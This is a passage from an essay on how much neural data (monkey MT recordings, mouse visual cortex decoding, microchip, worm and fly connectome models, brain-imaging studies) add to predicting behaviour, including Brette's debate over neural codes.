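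A neuron and a monkey that are equally sensitive get about the same proportion of trials right, but not necessarily the same trials. In *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* (1996), Britten, Newsome and colleagues examined trials on which the stimulus was the same but the monkey's choice differed. These included trials with zero coherence, where the dots had no overall direction and the monkey could only guess.

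Choice probability measures how well a neuron's firing rate predicts a monkey's choice when the stimulus stays the same. An observer sees the neuron's firing rates from two trials, one in which the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction and one in which it chose the opposite. The observer guesses that the higher rate came from the trial with the preferred choice. Choice probability is the chance that this guess is correct. It is 0.5 if the neuron's firing is unrelated to the choice, and 1 if the neuron always fires more when the monkey chooses its preferred direction.

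Across 299 neurons from four monkeys, the average choice probability was about 0.55. Firing was about 7% higher on trials when the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction. When Britten and colleagues tested the neurons one at a time, only about a quarter had a choice probability significantly different from 0.5, although 84% of those were above 0.5. One of the better cells reached 0.78 with random dots, but the researchers suspected that values above about 0.75 arose largely by chance.

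Even 0.55 overstates what a forecaster would gain, because the observer in the guessing game can compare two trials. With only one trial, and assuming that the firing rates before each choice follow bell curves of equal width, an average neuron would raise the chance of guessing the monkey's choice from 50% to between 53% and 54%, a gain of about 0.006 bits. The recording in the invented example of the colleague and Room 12 happened to add the same amount, but there her belief had already removed most of the uncertainty. When the dots are random, the display doesn't help predict the monkey's choice, so a full bit of uncertainty remains, and a single neuron removes less than a hundredth of it.

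Britten and colleagues inferred that the monkey pools signals from many neurons, so that no single one has much influence. But a monkey that could pool many neurons as sensitive as itself should easily outperform each of them. Shadlen, Britten and colleagues (1996) investigated this discrepancy with simulations in *A computational analysis of the relationship between neuronal and behavioral responses*. Noise shared among the neurons explains part of it, because shared noise limits how much pooling can help. The simulations could reconcile pooling with the monkey's performance if reaching a decision also adds a good deal of noise. In that case, even a complete recording of MT would leave some of the monkey's choices unpredictable, because part of the variation arises later.

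Shared noise also makes choice probability hard to interpret. A neuron that contributes nothing to the decision can still have a choice probability above 0.5 if its firing rises and falls with that of neurons that do contribute. Choice probability might also arise because areas forming the decision send signals back to MT. Urai and Murphy (2016) point out in *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities* that the measure reflects the animal's own judgment of the stimulus, and that it is not obvious how neurons at such an early stage come to carry that information. The relationship between firing and choice appeared within 50 milliseconds of the start of a neuron's response, and it weakened or vanished when the experimenters changed the task so that the neuron's signal was less informative. Both findings fit the idea that the signals help to produce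 the choice.

In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Britten and Newsome provided more direct evidence by changing neural activity in MT. Neurons there with similar preferred directions lie close together, so a weak electric current can excite a cluster of them. With the current on, monkeys chose the cluster's preferred direction more often, as if more of the dots had been moving that way. Activity in MT can therefore influence the judgment, even though any one cell's firing barely predicts it. But the current may have changed the monkey's choice by changing what it saw, so this result, like the one from Bickle's mice, does not refute premise 3, that neural detail adds little.

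### Fine detail in the mouse's visual cortex

Recording from one neuron at a time cannot show how much information a whole area contains. Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High precision coding in visual cortex*, recorded from up to 50,000 neurons at once in mice viewing striped patterns. They used linear regression to find weights for the neurons so that the weighted sum of their activity tracked the angle of the stripes, then tested these weights on trials not used in the fitting.

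A decoder could distinguish angles 0.35 degrees apart using activity in V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, and 0.37 degrees apart using activity in higher visual areas. In a behavioral experiment in another laboratory, a mouse could only tell apart angles that differed by at least 29 degrees, about 80 times as much.

The weights mattered because individual neurons were very unreliable and their errors were correlated. A decoder that treated the neurons as independent made errors about twice as large as one that could use some neurons to cancel the noise they shared with others. Precision was still improving as Stringer and colleagues included more neurons and more trials, so it had not yet reached a limit set by shared noise.

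Easier conditions in the neural recordings don't seem to explain the mice's poor performance. Stringer and colleagues tried shorter presentations, smaller patterns, faint moving stripes and faint stripes with added visual noise, and the neural threshold never rose above 2 degrees. Whether the mice were running or sitting still made little difference. Simple learning rules that adjusted the weights after each trial came close to the best linear decoder, so a brain doesn't need a laboratory's computing power to find good weights. Much cruder methods, such as relying on the single best neuron or learning from one example of each type, performed about as well as mice do in similar tasks.

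The team concluded that the limit lies in how the rest of the mouse's brain uses the information. The mouse may also use the fine detail for something other than its responses in the laboratory, such as guiding its movements, or may have learned more about the task than its behavior shows.

Other studies have found a closer match between neurons and behavior. Marius Pachitariu, who led the work with Carsen Stringer, attributes the difference to those studies having recorded from fewer neurons (Janelia Research Campus, *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups*, 2021). *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination* (Sriram, Li and colleagues, 2019), for instance, found that stimuli at the threshold of perception produced very sparse and unreliable responses in V1. Individual neurons did not reliably indicate the angle, but reliability improved quickly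 when neurons were combined. Sensory noise may therefore still limit how well a mouse discriminates faint, brief stimuli, while explaining little about its mistakes with clear ones.

The most important result for forecasting comes from recordings that Stringer and colleagues also made while mice performed a discrimination task. Variation in V1 did not explain the variation in the animals' behavior. Activity related to the behavior arose instead across a network of areas outside the sensory system. So a V1 recording can reveal the angle of the stripes, which the experimenter already knows, to within a fraction of a degree without helping to predict what the animal will do.

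### Brette's objection to neural codes

The experimenter fits the weights in such a decoder using the known angle on every training trial, but the mouse has no list of angles to learn from. Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, builds a general argument on this difference. When neuroscientists report that a neuron encodes some quantity, they have usually found a correlation between its firing and something they varied, but the brain may not use that correlation.

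The first of the argument's three parts is that neural codes depend on the details of the experiment. A neuron that fires 20 spikes per second for diagonal motion might fire 10 if the dots were dimmer and 30 if they moved faster. A rate of 20 therefore indicates diagonal motion only to someone who knows the brightness and speed, which can't be determined from the rate alone. The researchers in the monkey experiments knew both because they had fixed them.

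Second, a code carries information only for someone who already knows what its symbols stand for. An animal cannot independently check its neurons against the world, so it must learn about the world from regularities in how its sensations change, particularly when it acts. Brette thinks codes lack the structure to represent such relations. Third, neurons influence one another continuously and in loops, and an animal's movements change what it senses next, whereas the language of coding suggests a chain in which a stimulus produces a message that a later stage reads.

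*Neural coding*, Brette's (2019) reply to critics, includes an example of how the coding metaphor can mislead. Mammals locate high-pitched sounds mainly by comparing their loudness at the two ears, so researchers looked for neurons that encode the difference. They found some in the lateral superior olive, a part of the brainstem. The firing rates of these neurons rose or fell steadily with the difference, and this was the accepted account for decades. In 2018 a team reported that earlier researchers had been recording from the wrong cells. They had missed the neurons that send signals on to other areas, and those neurons fire only briefly when a sound comes from one side.

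The journal printed 27 commentaries alongside Brette's article. In one of the most direct challenges, *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, Barack and Jaegle (2019) object to Brette's claim that only a whole organism, and not its parts, can have a function. Biologists routinely say that the heart circulates blood and the kidneys clean it, although both serve the goals of the animal. Barack and Jaegle also defend codes as a link between neuroscience and psychology. Researchers can divide a mental ability into simpler and simpler abilities until the remaining tasks require no psychology. Encoding and decoding are useful near the end of this process because researchers can define both purely in terms of probabilities.

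On causation, Barack and Jaegle reply that a system full of loops can still consist of simple links between pairs of elements. Engineers often approximate continuous, circular systems closely by calculating their behavior in small steps. Brette answers with the example of three gears, each touching the other two. Any two would turn smoothly on their own, but all three together lock, so studying each pair separately would not reveal the problem.

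The gear example supports Barack and Jaegle more than Brette allows. The rule that two touching gears must turn in opposite directions is about pairs, but combined with a list of which gears touch, it predicts that a ring of three will jam. Brette is right that explaining the jam also requires knowing the arrangement, but it is hard to see how anyone could explain it without the rule.

Brette's other example is an office car park with ten spaces for twelve employees. Those who arrive late can't park, and any one of them could get a space by coming earlier. The boss wrongly concludes that everyone would find a space if they all came earlier. An experiment on one employee gives a correct result about that employee but a misleading idea of how the system works. Brette makes the same complaint about commentators who cite electrical stimulation of the brain as evidence for neural codes. Brette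 accepts that neural activity has effects but doubts that the coding metaphor describes them correctly. The example bears on explanation much more than prediction, though, since an employee's usual arrival time would still help predict whether she will find a space tomorrow.

The psychologist Randy Gallistel argues from behavior that brains use codes. Some animals steer by the sun, and he reasons that their brains must subtract the sun's direction from the direction of travel, and therefore encode both angles. Brette replies that this shows only that the animals behave as if they subtracted angles. The behavior does not show which neural processes produce it, or whether any of them resembles a subtraction. This reply is persuasive, and it applies equally to inferring particular brain states from a person's beliefs.

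Harnad (2019), in *Codes, communication and cognition*, accepts much of Brette's criticism but thinks it is aimed at a view that few people hold. He agrees that a neural code requiring a reader inside the head would be absurd, but says cognitive scientists already think in terms of causal processes. Brette concedes that the language of communication suits some problems. The eye has to turn light into electrical signals and send them through the optic nerve, which has limited capacity, so it is reasonable to ask how much information gets through. Brette's doubts grow as the supposed message becomes more abstract. A mind may construct the category "tree", in which case the world contains no such message to transmit.

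Part of the disagreement arises because "represent" has several meanings, which Stephan Pohl and colleagues, including Barack, tried to separate in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in 2026. The claim that a neuron represents a direction of motion might mean only that its firing varies with the direction. It might also mean that the firing varies with little else, or that other parts of the brain use the firing to guide behavior. Researchers can test the first meaning with tuning curves and decoders, and the second by showing the same motion at different speeds and brightnesses. Brette's first argument concerns the second meaning. The third requires evidence like that from MT, where stimulation changed the animal's choices. The decoder of Stringer and colleagues meets the first test with extraordinary precision, but this does not show that the mouse uses all that detail.

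### Codes as a guide to building AI

Harnad suggests judging a theory by whether someone can build a working system from it. One reason to think scientists understand the heart is that an artificial one can pump blood in its place. By that standard, neural coding has contributed less to intelligent machines than one might expect.

In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (2019), Santoro, Hill and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind note that artificial networks are ideal for studying codes, because researchers control the inputs and have full access to the internals. Yet at that time, the people who built successful systems seldom analyzed the systems' internal representations in depth. The paper's main example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human players at the board game Go. Its designers specified its goal, how its moves change the game, how it plans and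 how it learns, and none of this fundamentally depended on ideas about neural codes.

A grid cell is a neuron that fires whenever an animal is at one of several places arranged in a regular grid across its surroundings. When researchers trained artificial networks to track their own position, units with similar patterns developed. Because nobody had designed these patterns, Santoro and colleagues argue that they are explained mainly by the task and the learning method.

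Santoro and colleagues also give a reason to think that coding could never be a sufficient guide. Researchers who study codes examine how a system responds to a fixed set of stimuli. An agent that acts in the world has no such set, because its actions determine what it observes next. A full account of how it responds to inputs would still not explain how it comes to have those inputs. Brette welcomed this argument but regards coding as an invalid basis for theories of the brain, whereas Santoro and colleagues regard it as insufficient for designing AI.

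Neither conclusion establishes premise 5 of the skeptical argument, that an AI model's internals add as little to predictions as a person's neurons do. As Santoro and colleagues acknowledge, engineers can build a system without studying its representations and still learn something by studying them afterward. Researchers now apply decoders like those used on brains to the activations of language models.

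### From the laboratory to ordinary life

In many ways the dot experiments were a best case for prediction from neurons. The monkey held its gaze still and answered one question with two options, and the researchers chose the stimulus to suit the cell. Most everyday behavior depends less directly on sensory activity. The message about Room 12 is in clear print, so normal variation in the colleague's visual cortex will hardly ever change what she reads. Between reading it and setting off at two o'clock, she has to remember the meeting, finish or abandon whatever she is doing, and perhaps deal with someone who stops her in the corridor. If her sensory activity affects where she goes only through what she took the message to say, then measuring that activity won't improve a prediction of where she goes once her interpretation is known.

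Sensory noise matters more in judgments close to the limits of perception, such as when a driver looks for pedestrians in fog or a radiologist looks for a faint shadow on a scan. Their beliefs and desires leave a lot of uncertainty about what they will report, and some of that variation could well come from their sensory neurons. But recording from an average MT neuron raised the accuracy of a forecast by less than four percentage points under ideal conditions, and nobody can record from thousands of neurons in a driver's brain.

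Predicting most other behavior from neural data would require recording from areas more directly involved in the decision, like those where Stringer and colleagues found activity related to what their mice did. The method that works for vision is harder to apply there. An experimenter can set the angle of a pattern to 45 degrees and see which neurons respond, but cannot set a person's intention to attend a meeting in the same way, and usually has to ask the person about it.

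## Tests on a microchip, a worm and a fly

Recordings from the visual cortex cover only part of the brain, which may be one reason they predict an animal's choices poorly. Researchers can test this explanation by studying systems whose complete wiring they know, including an early microchip, a worm with 302 neurons and the fruit fly.

### A microchip with no missing data

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as if it were an animal. The Visual6502 team had removed the casing from a nearly identical chip, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, connect. This map is the chip's equivalent of a connectome, a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and their connections. Because every transistor follows the same known rule,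 the map was enough to build a simulator that tracks each one's state and can run old video games.

The chip's "behaviors" were three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator was too slow to run them for long, so Jonas and Kording studied the chip as it started each game.

Engineers already understand this chip. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch other parts on or off, and carries it out, for instance by adding two stored numbers. The circuit that does the adding is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would produce a similar description.

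One method is to look for types of cell in the wiring. An algorithm had grouped transistors in part of the chip by their connections, and some of the groups made sense. One contained transistors that hold a value in time with the chip's clock, and another contained transistors that mostly reverse a signal. But physically the chip has only one type of transistor, and nobody could tell from the groups that the chip fetches and carries out instructions.

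Jonas and Kording then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling others stopped only one or two games, and a few of these transistors seemed necessary only for Donkey Kong.

The chip's transistors carry out simple steps, such as adding two digits, and none is dedicated to a particular game. Some are needed only for Donkey Kong among the three games tested, because it relies on a step that the other two can start without. Calling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be a mistake. Similarly, a typewriter with a broken Z key could produce a letter about horses but not one about zebras, even though the key is also needed for words like "pizza". The lesions show which damage stops which of the three games, but they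 are a poor guide to what would stop a fourth.

To draw tuning curves, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted a transistor's rate against the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they presented has a direct role in setting it. The tuning probably arose because both the picture and the chip's activity change from one stage of the game to the next. Brette complains that a neuron's correlation with something in the experiment need not reveal what the neuron does. This is clearly true of these transistors, and researchers can also make the mistake of inferring function from correlation when they study artificial neurons.

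Jonas and Kording found that most pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, but that 64 transistors examined together switched simultaneously in patterns far from what independent switches would produce. Neuroscientists find the same combination in brains and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. In the chip, very simple interactions produce it. Activity averaged over whole regions of the chip also showed rhythms like those of a brain, but these are only a by-product of the chip's computation.

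Another method, Granger causality, tests whether the past activity of one region improves a forecast of another beyond what the second region's own past provides. It correctly detected that the chip's registers, which are small stores for numbers, influence its accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But during Pitfall, it did not detect the accumulator's influence on the registers.

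Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimensionality reduction, which looks for a few underlying signals that can be mixed to approximate the activity of all the transistors. They extracted six while the chip ran Space Invaders and compared them with 25 known signals in the chip. Some of the six followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. These signals matter, but finding them does not explain what the chip does with the data it reads. Jonas and Kording could also identify them only because they had a list of known signals, which nobody has for a brain.

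The chip's behavior was still perfectly predictable, because researchers could use the simulator to find out how any damage would affect any game it can run, without understanding the chip. The simulator is like the oracle in Chirimuuta's discussion, which gives perfect forecasts without reasons. A programmer who has read a game's instructions can also predict what a working chip will do with them, so for that purpose the transistors are conditionally irrelevant. The study's finding that complete data can fail to bring understanding therefore does not extend to prediction.

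### Could better experiments have worked?

Jonas and Kording advise caution in generalizing from a chip to a brain. Neurons are noisy and slow, work in parallel on a vast scale and typically have thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor. But several of the differences should make the chip easier to analyze. The chip has one type of transistor, whereas the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and the chip always does the same thing in the same conditions. Researchers who use a method that fails on the chip therefore need some reason to trust it on the brain.

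There may be such a reason for lesions. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster compares the chip with an experiment in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in young zebrafish. The chip either started a game or failed to, but the fish usually changed how they swam. Some swam less vigorously, as the researchers expected. Others swam more often after losing cells in an area thought to be important for swimming. Graded effects like these contain more information than a crash, though they are not necessarily easier to interpret.

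Jonas and Kording accept that the lesions might also have been more informative with a better task, such as one in which the chip performed the same arithmetic operation at every step. But they argue that while a programmer can arrange this for a chip, it is extremely difficult to find a task that makes an animal use only one aspect of its brain. Judging moving dots came closer to isolating one function in the monkeys than video games did in the chip, although the monkeys still had to pay attention, remember the rule and move their eyes.

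Benster suggests a more active approach, in which an experimenter changes the voltage on one transistor and watches its output to learn how a transistor works. The experimenter then does the same with a handful of transistors to discover logic gates, and then with larger circuits such as adders. The results, combined with the wiring diagram, might produce the description that engineers use. This would work because engineers built the chip as a hierarchy of modules, but Benster points out that we don't know whether the brain is organized in a similar way.

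A researcher might instead guess the chip's design and test the guess, for example by looking for an adder. Jonas and Kording agree that the right hypothesis would be fairly easy to test, but they think there are so many possible models of the brain that guessing may never succeed unless the brain is simple.

These replies weaken the study as a judgment of neuroscience, because it deliberately used each method naively. But each remedy they propose needs something the recordings lacked, such as a well-chosen task, an intervention or an idea about the design. The replies therefore support the claim that more recordings alone would not have been enough.

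### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimeter long. Researchers have mapped all 302 of its neurons and the roughly 5,000 synapses through which the neurons signal to one another. Researchers can also switch on chosen neurons with light, and have linked groups of neurons to forward movement, backward movement and sleep. Yet no one has been able to reliably predict what a worm will do from its wiring diagram, although the chip's wiring diagram was enough to simulate the chip.

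Eronen and Bringmann attribute much of the difficulty to neuromodulation. Some neurons release molecules that change how other neurons behave, so the same wiring can work differently at different times. For example, a neuron called AIA can be active when the worm is moving forward or when it is "dwelling" (moving slowly and often reversing), depending on whether the worm can smell food. Someone who knew only the wiring and AIA's activity could not tell what the worm was doing.

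This is good evidence that a wiring diagram is not enough, but weaker evidence against neural data in general. A fuller record could include the modulating molecules and the neurons that detect food. The chip's simulator included the corresponding information, because its builders knew exactly how each transistor responds to its inputs.

Hallinen, Dempsey and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding locomotion from population neural activity in moving C. elegans*, used neural activity instead of wiring. They recorded from most of the 188 neurons in the heads of crawling worms, using a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. A decoder estimated the worm's velocity and the curvature of its body from a weighted sum of each neuron's activity and its rate of change. The researchers fitted the weights on 60% of a recording and tested them on the rest. A score of 1 means perfect estimates,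 and 0 means estimates no better than always guessing the average.

In Hallinen and colleagues' main example, the decoder scored 0.76 for velocity and 0.60 for curvature, compared with 0.43 and 0.34 for the best single neuron. The median scores across 11 worms were lower, at 0.56 and 0.29. They also recorded from worms whose neurons glowed regardless of activity, to check whether the movement of the cells could affect the decoder's results. The decoder scored 0.30 for velocity and 0.04 for curvature in these worms, so part of its velocity score may not have come from neural activity.

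Eronen and Bringmann cite this study as evidence that the worm's nervous system does not reliably predict its behavior. However, the decoder estimated how the worm was moving at that moment, not what it would do next. Its accuracy also varied greatly between worms, possibly in part because some recordings had a stronger signal. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how well complete neural data could forecast behavior.

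Eronen and Bringmann add that models based on movement alone predict the worm's behavior more reliably and efficiently. As one example, they cite *A Markovian dynamics for Caenorhabditis elegans behavior across scales*, in which Costa, Ahamed and colleagues (2024) built a model from videos of 12 worms. The team described the worm's posture in each frame with five numbers, cut the recordings into sequences about 0.7 seconds long and sorted these into 1,000 types. For each type, they counted how often each of the others followed 0.75 seconds later. To simulate a worm, the model starts with one sequence and repeatedly draws the next at random according to those frequencies.

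The simulated worms reversed and turned about as often as the real ones. They also switched between fairly straight runs and bouts of turning at realistic rates, although these phases last much longer than the steps Costa and colleagues used to build the model. That is impressive for a model based on posture alone. But the comparison used the same worms that had supplied the frequencies, and matching how often worms turn doesn't show that the model can predict whether a particular worm will turn in the next five seconds.

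The two studies involved different tasks, so they don't show whether a worm's neural activity or its movements better predict its behavior. A fair test would forecast a worm's movements from its recent postures, then measure how much adding its neural activity improved the forecast. A 2019 paper, *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands*, did make predictions from neural activity, using recordings of about 100 neurons in each of five worms. But the researchers had immobilized the worms, so they had to infer the motor commands from neural activity too. Hallinen and colleagues found that immobilizing a worm changes which of its neurons are active together, so results from immobilized worms may not apply to crawling ones.

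### The fruit fly

A fruit fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet models built from its connectome have made many successful predictions. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated more than 125,000 neurons joined by about 50 million synapses. Each neuron follows the same two equations:

T dv/dt = g − (v − V₀)

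τ dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting level of −52 millivolts, and g represents the input it has recently received. When another neuron fires, g changes by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two. It rises if the sending neuron excites other neurons and falls if it inhibits them. Shiu and colleagues determined which neurons excite and which inhibit from predictions of the chemical each one releases. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and v returns to its resting level.

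The input fades quickly (τ is 5 milliseconds) and the voltage responds slowly (T is 20 milliseconds), so a sudden rise in g raises v by at most about 16% of that amount. Spikes would have to arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire with a single volley. The number of synapses between two neurons therefore matters a great deal in the model.

The predictions were mostly about how flies begin to feed. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, or feeding tube. In one test, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 types would have no effect, but 4 of them had an effect.

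So the model was right about 101 of the 106 types, but predicting "no effect" every time would have been right about 92. The model also found 10 of the 14 effective types with only one false alarm, which is more impressive. Over all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with the experiments. Without these 106 types, most of which had no effect, the figure was 84%.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had suggested that taste neurons known as Ir94e help attract flies to mildly salty food. The model predicted that activating them would make a fly less likely to extend its proboscis, but would not fully block the response to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions. In a separate circuit that makes flies groom their antennae, the model predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons would barely activate a particular cell despite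 having 78 synapses onto it, and recordings from flies confirmed this.

The model missed a cell type that seems to trigger feeding by inhibiting an inhibitory neuron, probably because every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it. Inhibiting a neuron that would already be active in a real fly therefore has no effect in the model. The model also failed on a cell type that seems to rely on neuromodulators, which it leaves out.

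*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 64 types of cell in the parts of the fly's brain that detect motion. The model predicts the activity of neurons rather than behavior. The connectome supplied about 1.5 million connections but left 734 values unknown, such as how fast each type of cell responds. The researchers set these values by training the model to detect motion in videos, without recordings from flies.

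They trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted a preference for light or dark in all 32 cell types where the answer was known. They also identified the cells known to respond to particular directions of motion. Versions with the real wiring but random values for the unknowns still predicted preferences for light or dark, but did poorly on direction. Versions built only from data on which cell types connect, without the detailed wiring, did poorly overall. So the predictions depended on both low-level data and a description of what the circuit is for, which belongs to Marr's top level.

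Wiring is a better guide to neurons' activity in sparsely connected networks than in densely connected ones. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits. They trained copies that had the same connections as the originals, but the strengths of those connections had to be found through training. When only 10% of the possible connections existed, the activity of neurons in the copies had a typical correlation of 0.85 with the originals. With 80%, it fell to 0.38, because densely connected networks can do the same job in many ways. When the copies started with rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 in both cases.

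### A simulated fly in a simulated body

In October 2026, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, by Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, extended the approach to the fly's nerve cord, which controls its legs. Their model has 172,433 neurons and keeps all of Shiu and colleagues' values, including 0.275 millivolts per synapse. Shiu and colleagues chose that value to make sugar activate the neuron that lifts the proboscis, so that result is not an independent test of the original model.

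Minnick and colleagues defined success in advance for 15 pathways with known roles. Seven passed, including those for responses to sweet and bitter tastes, escape from approaching objects, steering, and grooming with the front legs. Signals generally got through when a pathway supplied at least about 2% of the target neuron's input. One escape pathway failed at its last step because the real neurons there are joined by an electrical connection, which the connectome does not record. Adding the connection by hand restored the response.

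Even some of the successes were partial. To pass the steering tests, the model had to increase the drive to the legs on one side when a neuron on that side was activated. In the simulated body, the increased drive turned the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns toward it. Real steering neurons seem to work partly by reducing leg activity that is already under way, and the silent model has no such activity to reduce.

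Minnick and colleagues put the model in a simulated body and placed it in arenas with walls and sources of odor. The model reached 95% of the sources. When they rewired it so that each neuron kept the same number of connections but connected to different partners, it reached 18%.

However, a hand-written rule calculated the direction of each turn from the difference in odor between the left and right. The network's main contribution to approaching an odor was a number for how attractive the odor was. In a simpler arena, removing the mushroom body, a region involved in learning about smells, stopped the fly from reaching any source. When Minnick and colleagues then held the attractiveness near its usual value, the fly reached every source again. The experiment shows that the real wiring produces a suitable value for attractiveness, but not that it computes which way to steer.

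Realistic movement is even weaker evidence when researchers train the link between brain and body. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) give a deliberately absurd example in *The digital sphinx*, where a roundworm's connectome controlled a simulated fly's body. A separate network learned to translate the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements, and the fly walked very realistically. Similar doubts apply to the videos of fly brains playing video games that spread online in September 2026. According to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, most of those with available code did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one acknowledged that it had learned a single track and made little use of what the fly saw.

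### When complete wiring is enough

How well researchers can predict a system depends less on how many parts it has than on whether they know what each part does with its inputs. Eronen and Bringmann argue that if the worm's 302 neurons are so hard to predict, predicting a human brain with about 85 billion must be rather hopeless. But the chip has more than ten times as many transistors as the worm has neurons, and its simulator predicts it perfectly because researchers know exactly what each transistor does. For the fly, a crude rule works well on short, strong pathways from the senses to the muscles, but fails where ongoing activity, electrical connections or neuromodulators matter. The worm's wiring diagram leaves out neuromodulation too, and its neurons change their roles with context.

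The questions also differed. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked what would happen if someone activated or silenced a particular neuron, starting from a silent brain. The worm studies dealt with animals crawling spontaneously, which is closer to the everyday behavior that premise 3 concerns. Someone who knows that a fly is hungry and has just tasted sugar can already predict that it will extend its proboscis. The connectome also shows which neurons a researcher could silence to prevent this, so its advantage is clearest for interventions. The Ir94e neurons are a partial exception, because the model also showed which way a whole class of tastes would push the fly's behavior.

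One fly's connectome can predict how other flies feed because their feeding circuits are similar. It may not show what an individual fly has learned, since learning can change the strength of connections without changing which neurons connect. Minnick and colleagues showed this in a version of their model adjusted to respond more realistically to odors. Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the source of an odor. After the researchers paired the odor with a punishment signal that weakened certain synapses, none did. Two flies with the same wiring diagram could therefore respond to a smell in opposite ways, and the easiest way to tell them apart would be to observe their behavior near its source.

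## What brain data add to the prediction and explanation of people

Nobody has mapped a human connectome, so most attempts to predict people from their brains rely on scans. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows the brain's structure, such as the thickness of the cortex. Functional MRI tracks oxygen in the blood, which changes with the activity of nearby neurons. Researchers often scan people who are lying still and measure the functional connectivity between each pair of regions, which is how closely their activity rises and falls together.

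### How closely scans track traits

The median brain-imaging study includes about 25 people. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) tested whether samples that small are enough to link differences between brains to differences in intelligence or mental health, using three of the largest collections of scans, from about 50,000 people in total. The main analysis correlated the thickness and connectivity of the brains of 3,928 American children aged nine or ten with 41 other measures, including test scores and symptoms.

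A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The median size of about 11 million correlations, ignoring the sign, was 0.01, and only the top 1% were larger than 0.06. The largest correlation that held up in a separate group of children was 0.16. Results were similar in two collections of adult scans, so the children's age doesn't explain the small correlations.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one quantity that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1%. Suppose scores on a test average 100, with a standard deviation of 15, and have a correlation of 0.1 with the strength of some connection in the brain. For a person whose connection is one standard deviation stronger than average, the best guess of the score rises from 100 to 101.5. The typical error of such guesses falls from 15 points to 14.9. A forecaster predicting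 only whether someone will score above or below average would be right 50% of the time by chance, and 53% of the time if they knew whether the connection was stronger or weaker than average. Knowing the activity of an average MT neuron improved forecasts of a monkey's choice by about as much.

Correlations this small are also hard to detect. In a sample of 25, chance alone can shift a correlation by as much as 0.5 in either direction, so two samples of that size can lead to opposite conclusions about the same question. A correlation has to be about 0.4 to be statistically significant in a sample of 25, so a study that small can detect a true correlation of 0.1 only when chance has greatly exaggerated it. Journals prefer significant results, so they are most likely to publish the exaggerated correlations, which are the least likely to replicate.

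A single planned test needs roughly 8/r² people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r. That is about 300 people for a correlation of 0.16, 800 for 0.1 and 2,200 for 0.06. Researchers who test thousands of connections need a stricter significance threshold, or they will find spurious results like the brain activity one team detected in a dead salmon. Marek and colleagues calculated that, with such a threshold, detecting a correlation of 0.06 takes about 9,500 people.

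### Longer scans and better models

Combining many weak signals can get more information out of a scan. Marek and colleagues also trained multivariate models, which give each connection a weight and add up the results, as the decoders for the mouse's visual cortex did. The best model predicted crystallized intelligence (learned knowledge, such as vocabulary) in new children with a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the best single connection. But the models' accuracy was on average 0.29 lower in new children than in the children used to train them, even with about 2,000 children in each group.

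Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that this fall comes from scoring a model on the people it was trained on, which exaggerates the accuracy of any flexible model. The exaggeration disappeared when they used the standard remedy, cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train a model on part of the sample and test it on the rest. Spisak and colleagues then used a different algorithm on high-quality scans of young adults, and found that 75 to 500 people were enough for reliable results on five of the six measures they tried. With the algorithm that Marek and colleagues had used, samples of that size were enough for three of the six.

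Another remedy is to scan each person for longer. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, examined predictions of 76 traits and other measures in nine datasets. Up to about 20 minutes per person, doubling scan length improved prediction almost as much as doubling the number of people. Beyond that, adding people helped more. In one dataset, 14-minute scans of 200 people predicted a general score for cognitive ability with a correlation of 0.33. Scanning 700 people for the same time raised this to 0.45, whereas scanning the original 200 for 58 minutes raised it to 0.40.

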